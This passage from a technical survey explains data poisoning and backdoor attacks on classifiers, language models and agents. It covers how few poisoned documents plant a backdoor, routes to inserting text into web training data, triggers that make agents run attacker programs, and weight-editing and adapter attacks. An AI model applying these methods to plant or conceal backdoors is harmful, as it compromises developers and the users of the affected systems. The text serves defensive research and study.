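The bad rule therefore disagrees with the labels more often than the true rule does whenever η is below one half. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the bad rule misjudges 5% of travellers, the true rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and the bad rule with 41%. With enough examples, the officer can tell the two rules apart.

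Random label errors increase the number of examples needed. Detecting a difference of size s between two rates takes on the order of 1/s² examples, so the sample grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the officer needs about 25 times as many examples as with perfect labels, and when 49% are wrong, about 2,500 times as many. At 50% the labels carry no information, so no sample is large enough. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing even when the rules are simple, so even with enough data, it may not be feasible to find that rule.

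Attackers who choose the errors can do the same damage with far fewer. In the model that Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analyse, each example is honest with a fixed probability, and otherwise an adversary supplies any input with any label. The adversary knows the true rule and everything the learning algorithm has done so far. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless the share of malicious examples is below

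ε/(1 + ε)

For a target error of 5%, this is about 4.8%. More data and more computing power make no difference.

A simplified version of the proof uses the sign classifier. Suppose an unusual design makes up 5% of the signs on the road. Two rules are possible. They agree about every other sign, but under one the unusual design means "stop" and under the other it means "speed limit". The developer collects 10,000 honest photographs, of which 500 show the unusual sign with its correct label. An attacker adds 500 photographs of the same sign with the opposite label. These make up only 4.8% of the 10,500 photographs, but the labels for the unusual sign are now evenly split. The data would look the same whichever rule was true, so the algorithm can do no better than chance at choosing between them. If it chooses the wrong rule, it misreads 5% of the signs on the road.

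If the same share of wrong labels had been spread at random across the legitimate photographs, only about 24 of the 500 unusual signs would have been mislabeled, and the correct labels on those 500 would have outnumbered the wrong ones by about 20 to one.

Kearns and Li also show that some protection is possible. For a finite set of rules, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements succeeds, given enough data, if malicious examples make up less than ε/4 of the total, or 1.25% for a 5% target error rate. Later work considers a stronger attacker, who creates "nasty noise" by choosing which honest examples to corrupt instead of getting a random share of them. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) describes an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers that tolerates nasty noise at a rate proportional to ε, if the data are suitably distributed. *Is nasty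 noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) extends a more general guarantee for efficient algorithms from malicious to nasty noise, at a rate of the same order.

The 4.8% limit applies to a guarantee that must hold for every possible distribution of inputs, including one in which the disputed sign makes up exactly 5% of the total, so a model trained on real data may tolerate more poisoning. But the limit is about overall error, and many attackers want only one particular input to go wrong. If the unusual sign appeared in just ten of the 10,000 photographs, ten false labels would be enough for a tie. A backdoor trigger may not occur in the honest data at all, in which case there are no correct labels for the attacker to outnumber.

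### Whether attacks and accidents share a defect

Ford and colleagues' results suggest that attacks and random noise expose the same errors, but do not explain why those errors exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these errors come from patterns that help a model get ordinary inputs right.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number calculated from an input, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. Suppose there are two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the feature f has an average of zero. The feature is useful if E[y f(x)] is above zero, so that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if the average of y f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for each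 input. Some features are useful but fragile, because a tiny change to the input can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, even if the feature is fragile or people can't see it.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each of a set of CIFAR-10 photographs imperceptibly so that a standard network would put it in the wrong category, then labeled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labeled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

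If the alterations were meaningless, the new networks should have scored no better than chance, which is 10%. They scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random. In a harder version, all the images in a category got the same wrong label, so a network that learned what people see in the dog images would have mislabeled real dogs. The networks still scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. They must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for real photographs.

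This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the falsely labelled pictures. The more a type learned from them, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled it.

Other researchers soon qualified these conclusions. Gabriel Goh calculated that a small part of the accuracy in the random version came from visible features that had leaked into the data. Leakage cannot explain the 43.7%, because the visible features in that version pointed to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious problem by constructing adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and could not be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their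 account does not cover these cases. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one set of weights, and argues for treating them separately.

Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to alien patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a truly useful feature should help a model learn good general representations, not just pass one classification test.

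Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the size of the region that a network assigns to each category. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was over 90% confident that the image belonged to a chosen category, such as "cat". After repeating this many times, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a standard network's "cat" images varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of a single category varied in only 10 to 20. If the network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a truck is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

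Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better. Even the most resistant networks had regions of about 250 dimensions by the same measure, and only a few of the images from them looked like a recognisable horse, dog or deer. The method may explain part of the pattern. If a network becomes confident after a very small change to the starting noise, the final images are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction whatever the network has learned. The correlation also doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network safer. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists this account alongside fragile features and several older geometric ideas, without choosing between them.

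The accounts have different implications for ordinary failures. If Ford and colleagues are right, a developer who measures a model's errors on noisy inputs also learns something about attacks. Fragile features are harder to notice, because they improve the score on ordinary inputs. Most of the images in Salvatore and colleagues' "cat" region look like static, so a camera would almost never produce one by accident and normal testing would miss them. Attackers probably exploit some defects that also cause accidents and others that would do no harm without an attack.

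### Accidents that are not random

Many real accidents cause errors that are related to one another or to the model, although all these comparisons treat accidental errors as independent of both. Ford and colleagues tested a network on photographs with heavy Gaussian noise, and it classified 57% correctly. On a published version of the same noisy photographs, saved as compressed JPEG files, it classified only 10% correctly, although people can hardly see the difference. The network labeled one picture a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but labeled the compressed copy a submarine. Compression changes pixels in a regular pattern, so its effects need not cancel out, even though nobody designed it to fool a classifier.

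Training against attacks does not necessarily help with such accidents. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on adversarial examples, and it coped better with noise and blur than an ordinary network. But on images with severely altered contrast, it got 55.3% right, while the ordinary network got 85.7%.

Labelling mistakes can also cluster. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of input, both of which belong to the category. The rare kind makes up 10% of the data and gets the wrong label 60% of the time, while the common kind gets the wrong label 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong and so disagree with the true rule, but only 47.2% disagree with a false rule that excludes the rare kind. An algorithm that minimises disagreements will choose the false rule, however much data it has. Something similar could happen if tired labellers regularly mistook one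 unusual sign for another.

Independent mistakes can be as harmful as malicious ones if an algorithm learns only from positive examples, such as photographs of stop signs with no other signs for comparison. Kearns and Li proved that random mislabelling is then subject to the same limit of ε/(1 + ε). Their reasons for studying a malicious adversary included accidents such as faulty hardware and bursts of errors on a transmission line, which can corrupt data unpredictably. A developer who can't rule out such faults can't rely on the higher limit for random errors, even if no one is attacking the system.

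## Corrupted training data

A model learns from a corrupted training example in the same way as from a correct one. If one photograph in a training batch of 32 has a wrong label, it has a weight of 1/32 in the average gradient and moves the parameters slightly towards predicting that label. Later batches may move them back. The error lasts if updates in the same wrong direction recur often enough, or if little correct data counteracts them.

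Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Ordinary faults can have the same effect. Suppose a bug in website software put the same odd code on 250 pages, followed each time by garbled text. Training on those pages would affect a model in the same way as if an attacker had written them.

### Mislabelled, duplicated and meaningless data

Scattered labelling mistakes do limited harm, but clustered ones do more, as in Angluin and Laird's example of a rare kind of input that usually gets the wrong label.

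Duplicating a training example gives it extra weight. A photograph that appears 100 times in the training set counts 100 times in the total loss, so if a faulty download script makes many copies of one mislabelled photograph of a sign, the copies can outweigh dozens of correct labels on similar signs. Exact copies are easy to delete, but near-copies, such as the same news article with different website menus around it, are harder to find.

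Training on meaningless text changes a language model's parameters without teaching it anything useful. Halder and colleagues measured the damage in models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added varying amounts of corruption to ordinary web text and compared each model with one of the same design, trained on the same schedule with clean data. Some of the corruption was random characters, and some was French translations of English documents. They inserted it deliberately and always after a fixed marker, so it is only a stand-in for the more varied corruption in a real web crawl.

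Their measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

C εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share of the training text and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a is 2, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. If a is 1, the same cleaning cuts the damage only to a tenth. In the experiments a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

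### Why a smooth model predicts a square law

The simplest account of training predicts that a should be 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w. Its loss on clean data is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and its loss on corrupted data is (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε) w²/2 + ε (w − 1)²/2

The slope of this expression is w − ε, so the minimum is at w = ε, where the loss on clean data is ε²/2 instead of 0. That loss is 0.005 with 10% corruption and only 0.00005 with 1%.

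The rise is small because the clean loss curve is flat at its minimum, so moving a short distance away barely raises the loss. Halder and colleagues prove that the square law generally holds for any number of parameters if the losses are smooth, the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum, and training reaches that minimum.

Real training usually stops early, while the clean loss still has a slope. A short move along that slope changes the loss in proportion to its length, which adds a term proportional to ε. That could explain an exponent of 1, but not a fractional one.

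Halder and colleagues attribute the fractional exponents to rare examples. In a simplified version of their analysis, a model must learn thousands of separate facts, and each training example bears on only one of them. If every fact has plenty of clean examples, corruption shifts what the model learns about each one by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss rises with ε². If each fact has only a few clean examples, most facts are not corrupted at all. The number of corrupted facts is proportional to ε, but the damage to each does not shrink with ε, so the loss rises in proportion to ε. In the full analysis, some examples are far more informative than others, and the training procedure caps the influence of extreme ones. The best cap depends on ε, which makes the exponents fractional.

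The proofs are exact for this simplified model, but applying it to real language models requires assumptions about training that Halder and colleagues leave as open questions. Whether or not those assumptions hold, where the measured exponent a is close to 1, removing the last traces of junk helps more than it would under the square law.

### What attackers try to change

Some attackers want to make a model worse in general. They choose examples whose gradients all push in the same harmful direction, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. The developer is likely to notice, because the model does badly on ordinary tests.

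A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that the attacker has chosen, so overall accuracy hardly changes. The contractor who wanted a rival's bid to go to the spam folder was attempting this. An attacker can also target a kind of task. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes tests in which ten poisoned examples taught language models to include a certain kind of detail, such as a year, in their answers to one type of request. The poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average, so they had learned a general pattern and not just memorised the examples. The behaviour was harder to teach when the detail was a person's name or when the answers were long.

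A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only on inputs that contain a trigger. For example, a classifier can learn to label a stop sign with a white square as "speed limit". Because the training data also contains thousands of clean photographs of stop signs, the classifier can lower its loss on both clean and poisoned photographs only by making its output depend on the square. Clean data therefore helps the attacker by keeping the behaviour hidden. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents, reports that an attacker must add enough poisoned data to install the backdoor, but if the poisoned data outnumbers the clean data, the behaviour starts to appear without the trigger.

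In a clean-label attack, an attacker might put white squares on photographs of speed limit signs. Labellers then correctly mark the photographs as speed limits, so checking the labels reveals no mistakes. If the attacker also blurs the signs a little, the square becomes an easier clue than the number, and the classifier learns to rely on it.

Anyone who writes pretraining text for a language model controls both the input and the "label", which is the next token. The nearest equivalent to a clean-label attack is a set of texts that are each correct and harmless when read alone. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model answer everyday questions concisely while under instructions to favour a subject such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer in which software could detect the favouritism. The remaining answers included a correct conversion of 15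 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other models fine-tuned on these answers still became much more likely to name the chosen subject as a favourite. The attack's success rate varied by subject, and in one model it was 96% for Ronald Reagan and 12% for Catholicism.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to write roughly 155,000 documents of average length. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs that many.

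The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and trained additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. To test the backdoor, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

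With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size and perplexity rose by more than 200, but with 100 it did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor worked on the largest model even though that model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

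Souly and colleagues then planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. They suggest that learning takes a certain number of separate updates, and a batch produces only one update however many poisoned examples it contains.

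The result also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them when it was not. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service for customers. (Fine-tuning attacks that remove safeguards altogether work differently, since they have no need to stay hidden.)

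Further training on clean text slowly reduced the German backdoor's success rate over at least 1,700 steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they could not find a rule for this from three cases. Other planted behaviour has proved more durable. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, reports that clean fine-tuning reduced one attack's success only from 81% to 80%.

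The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour, measured before the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive fine-tuning, or whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents.

### Getting text into the training set

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that this was practical for some well-known sources, such as image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of the domains on those lists had expired, so anyone could buy them. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, would have cost about $60. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text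 in the copies of Wikipedia that developers use. Those copies come from scheduled snapshots, so an attacker who edits a page just before a snapshot can get false text into the copy even if volunteers soon correct the page.

Wikipedia is now a small part of some large datasets. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, while general web pages make up 97%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines posting comments as a way to put text on ordinary websites. It splits the chance that a planted comment reaches the training set into three parts.

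First, the page has to allow comments. Graf and colleagues found them on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The comment then has to survive the software that strips a page down to plain text, which happened in 71.9% of cases. Finally, the page has to pass the filters for format, language and quality, which 5.5% did. Multiplying these gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134

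or about 0.13%. For 250 comments to survive, an attacker would have to try 250 / 0.00134, or about 186,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail at once because the page takes no comments. An attacker who could recognise such pages in advance would need only about 6,300 pages with comment sections.

These estimates have several weaknesses. To avoid harming anyone, Graf and colleagues inserted the comments into stored copies of pages instead of posting them on real websites, and they tested posting on their own installation of WordPress. Their figures therefore leave out the effects of moderators, spam filters and login requirements. They also used the filters of a single dataset, and other developers' filters may be stricter or more lenient.

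Surviving comments are also much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, averaging 37.5 words against 1,680 tokens, so it is unclear whether 250 such comments would plant a backdoor. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the false claims. Online advertisements were useless to an attacker because their content loads separately and never reaches the extracted text.

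Graf and colleagues also trained models on text of this kind, without a trigger, to see whether it would make them prefer one company to a competitor. When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of helpful and safe replies, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

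### From web text to an agent's actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run a program of the attacker's choice on the user's machine, even after a full course of later, clean training. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models to carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, using clean example conversations, clean comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

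They compared two types of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of text that occurs naturally in a particular organisation's work, so a user's own request could set off the backdoor with no further action by the attacker. The second type of trigger also worked with examples of that text that were not in the poisoned documents.

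| Parameters | Ordinary-text trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary-text trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 tries makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it overstates how reliably a backdoor works on a single try. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the results differed a lot between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger.

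Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and poisoned models of all sizes wrote commands about as well as clean ones. Without the trigger, the finished agents showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of attempts.

This attack used far more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues' did. A 0.1% share is roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues tried 250, the success rate was zero at all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model showed the behaviour on 1.4% of prompts. These smaller experiments were single runs, so they are weak evidence about exact thresholds, but they suggest that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

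Planting 500,000 documents through comments would be hard. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues reported, an attacker would have to try more than 370 million pages. Even an attacker who commented on every page that allowed it would reach only 0.13% of the documents in the archive, and a much smaller share of the words.

### Whether the number or the share matters

*SilentCall* supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In the 161 fine-tuning runs it reports on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often did, regardless of the amount of clean data.

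Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their attack. Doubling the number of poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 made no difference when their share of the dataset stayed at 40%.

The two results are probably compatible, because clean data counteracts some planted behaviours but not others. A rare trigger appears in no clean document, so clean examples do little to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour. But in this experiment Draganov and colleagues planted a general preference without a trigger, and any ordinary text that bears on that preference will tend to restore the original one. This could be tested directly by planting the same preference with and without a trigger and varying the amount of clean data.

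Graf and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since they also planted a preference without a trigger. When the poisoned share was fixed at 0.1%, their largest base model was trained on about 20 times as much poisoned text as their smallest, but the shift in preference was almost the same, at 19.0 and 18.6 percentage points. But the effect may have reached a ceiling at that share, since at 0.001% the shift was 11.2 points in the largest model and only 3.0 in the smallest.

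*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why reducing the poisoned share of the training data may do little to stop a backdoor. It analyses a single artificial neuron trained on simulated data, of which a share π is poisoned. If the neuron can only use features fixed in advance, the trigger strength required is proportional to 1/√π. If the neuron can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength is proportional to only 1/π^¼. When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger therefore has to be 100 times stronger with fixed features but only ten times stronger with a learned one. Because the required strength still grows as the share falls, the analysis does not prove that only the number of poisoned examples matters.

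Many studies cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data, because they change both together. *Thought-Transfer* reports that success rose from zero to over 80% as the poisoned share rose to 2%, but in a dataset of fixed size, a larger share also means more poisoned examples.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

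Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of clean and poisoned text and found that larger models were more vulnerable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small add-on files that modify a model. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at most 15 in one with 7 billion. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number needed was about the same for larger and smaller models, although the larger ones were also trained on more clean text.

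Graf and colleagues' larger models, by contrast, lost more of the planted preference during instruction tuning. The model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Before instruction tuning, the larger models were affected at least as badly as the smaller ones.

The difference may again come from the trigger. None of the clean examples in Hu and colleagues' later training contained the trigger, so they did not correct the behaviour. In the largest model, the success rate with the ordinary-text trigger rose from 30.2% to 92.0% during the first stage of fine-tuning, because the model was learning the conversation format in which the behaviour could appear. By contrast, any example of a balanced answer could correct the preference that Graf and colleagues studied. Larger models generally learn more from each example,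 which would help an attacker during pretraining and the developer afterwards.

In extra experiments, Hu and colleagues gave each model size an amount of clean text proportional to its parameters and added 50,000 documents with the rare trigger. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. The lack of a steady trend is a reason for caution, though each figure comes from one run. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but those models are far bigger than any in these pretraining experiments.

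### Filtering and tracing the data

One defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that using a language model as a judge, or searching for unusually frequent words, could stop several conventional attacks. But filtering is difficult when a small number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack to work. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach the filter, it has to catch more than 99% of them to leave fewer than 250. A filter that strict may also remove a lot of good text. If it wrongly rejects 1% of 100 million good documents, the developer loses a million of them.

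Removing duplicates did not help in Graf and colleagues' tests because it compared whole documents, and comments on different pages belong to different documents. Looking for suspicious formats also has limits. Hu and colleagues found that describing the planted behaviour in plain prose worked far better than demonstrating it in sample conversations, and plain prose is harder to pick out.

Another approach uses how quickly a model learns each example. A trigger is usually an easy clue, so the loss on poisoned examples tends to fall sooner than on clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a filter that selects the examples with the lowest loss and trains a model on them to strengthen the backdoor. The developer then uses that model to find the rest of the poison, deletes it and trains a new model on what is left. Clean examples that are easy to learn can be mistaken for poison.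 The method also depends on poison being easier to learn than clean data, which may not be true for an attack with no trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that defenders can find such triggers. An attacker with access to a model's code can in principle hide a trigger as securely as an encrypted message. Poisoning cannot hide one that securely, because the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples in a practical amount of computing time. A defender's program can therefore learn to recognise it from similar examples. However, the proof assumes that the defender's examples are labelled by whether they contain the trigger, and a developer with a suspicious dataset has no such labels.

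Draganov and colleagues' attack got past all 11 data defences they tried, including filters. They gave one language model a full description of the attack and asked it to remove the poisoned examples, and had another reword every answer, but neither method reliably stopped the attack. Tests of the finished model sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but less often when the preference depended on a trigger.

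This attack requires the attacker to supply a large share of the fine-tuning data, which is a weakness. A developer who records where each part of a dataset came from (its provenance) would at least know whom to check. Graf and colleagues suggest similar measures for web text. Developers could strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post.

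Knowing where data came from doesn't show that it is trustworthy. An attacker can publish a website or, as Souly and colleagues point out, could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data. Dataset publishers can list a digital fingerprint for each file, so that a program can reject files that have since changed. This keeps out files replaced by an attacker who has bought an expired domain, but it also rejects images that a website has harmlessly resized, and it can't detect a file that was poisoned before its fingerprint was recorded.

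Good records also help with accidents. A developer who finds garbled text from one faulty website can remove everything else from that source without deciding whether the problem was deliberate. But deleting the text does not change a model that has already learned from it. If the fault came in during pretraining, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

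## Tampered models and components

An attacker who only poisons data has to rely on someone else's training to produce the backdoor. A supplier who trains the model can retrain it until the backdoor works and the model still passes ordinary tests. The supplier can also rewrite the training program, set individual weights by hand or choose the random numbers that training starts from.

### A stop sign with a sticky note

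In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied a customer who sends a trainer a network design and training data, and gets back trained weights. The customer keeps some labelled examples private and accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on them. The trainer can change anything about the training but not the design, so the part of the network that recognises the trigger has to fit into the existing weights.

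They used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, classed as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. They added the trigger to copies of the photographs, labelled the stop signs in those copies as speed-limit signs, and put the copies in the training data.

A network without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0% on clean signs. The backdoored networks scored 89.3% (square trigger), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower), but misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs bearing the triggers as speed limit signs. When the researchers put a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, a backdoored network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who checked only average accuracy might have accepted all three backdoored networks. Checking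 each class separately could have raised suspicion, because the bomb network recognised 76.3% of clean speed limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor.

The backdoor also survived when Gu and colleagues adapted a network trained on US traffic signs to Swedish ones. They kept its early layers and retrained the final ones from scratch on clean photographs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network adapted from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

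A supplier can strengthen such a backdoor by hand. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. After the same retraining on Swedish signs, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and to 68.3% on clean signs.

### Editing weights without training

An attacker can also change a finished model directly. The BadEdit method treats parts of a language model as a lookup table in which an internal pattern (the key) retrieves an association (the value). It computes a small change to the weights that makes a trigger in the input retrieve the attacker's value and leaves other lookups roughly unchanged. The method needs only about 15 examples, and the BadEdit paper reports high success rates on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B.

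In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested BadEdit on three newer open models. They used two tasks, labeling reviews as positive or negative and sorting news stories into four topics.

| Model | Task | Accuracy without trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Reviews | 61.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | News | 28.7% | 0% |
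| Llama-3.2-3B | Reviews | 49.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | News | 32.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reviews | 81.9% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | News | 51.5% | 0% |

The attack clearly became less effective, but the Llama results are hard to interpret. Guessing would score 50% on reviews and 25% on news, so those models could barely do the tasks. The 40% success rate covers only the stories that the model had classified correctly, about a third of the total. The Qwen results are better evidence. Li and colleagues suggest that newer models have more layers, which weaken the effect of editing only two of them. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and the newer models have 16 to 36.

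Another editing method works on some newer models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used gradients to find the weights that most affected a chosen output and adjusted them step by step. Changing about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters took under six minutes. Of 18 models, eight produced the attacker's exact phrase at the default edit size, and two more did so after larger edits. The eight included Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, close relatives of models on which BadEdit did poorly.

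This is a lenient test, since the phrase had to appear only once in a single reply. Some edits also damaged the model badly. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on ordinary prompts rose from 33 to almost 10,900, which any user would notice. Of the six models that Tanveer compared with their originals on ordinary prompts, only Phi-2 stayed within the chosen limit on changes in behaviour. A failed trigger can also mislead, since one did not work on Gemma-2-2B but three others did. Li and colleagues' finding therefore applies to BadEdit, and perhaps to similar methods, but not to weight editing in general.

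Some attackers edit a model to expose private data. Li and colleagues describe an attack that alters a base model before a customer fine-tunes it on private records. The change makes it easier for the attacker to work out from the fine-tuned model's answers which records the customer used.

### Adapters and shared training

Many developers share adapters, small files that change a model's behaviour without replacing it. The commonest kind, LoRA, leaves each original table of weights W alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

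W + BA

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million weights, but the adapter matrices B and A together may contain only 65,536. People download adapters casually and can learn little by reading the numbers in them.

In an attack called LoRATK, the attacker trains one malicious adapter and merges it with popular adapters that other people made. According to Li and colleagues, the merged adapters still work as advertised, so users have no obvious reason to reject them, and the attacker can reuse the malicious adapter without further training.

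Federated learning gives outsiders another way to supply weights. Many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker who controls a device can send any change, even one that training on real data would not produce. If the server averages changes from 100 devices, the attacker can multiply a change by 100 to cancel the division. If the honest changes are small, the shared model then moves almost exactly where the attacker wants.

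A server can cap the size of each change, but an attacker may then send smaller ones over many rounds. Some systems encrypt individual changes to protect privacy, which makes a malicious one harder to spot. A device with a broken camera can send harmful changes by accident, but they would not normally be 100 times too large.

Gu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a related form of collaborative training, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They note that ordinary testing would probably reveal such an attack, because the model fails on the whole class without needing a trigger.

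### Compression that wakes a backdoor or breaks a model

To run a model on a phone or a cheaper computer, developers often quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A simple 4-bit method divides the largest weight in a table by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to the nearest step. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.

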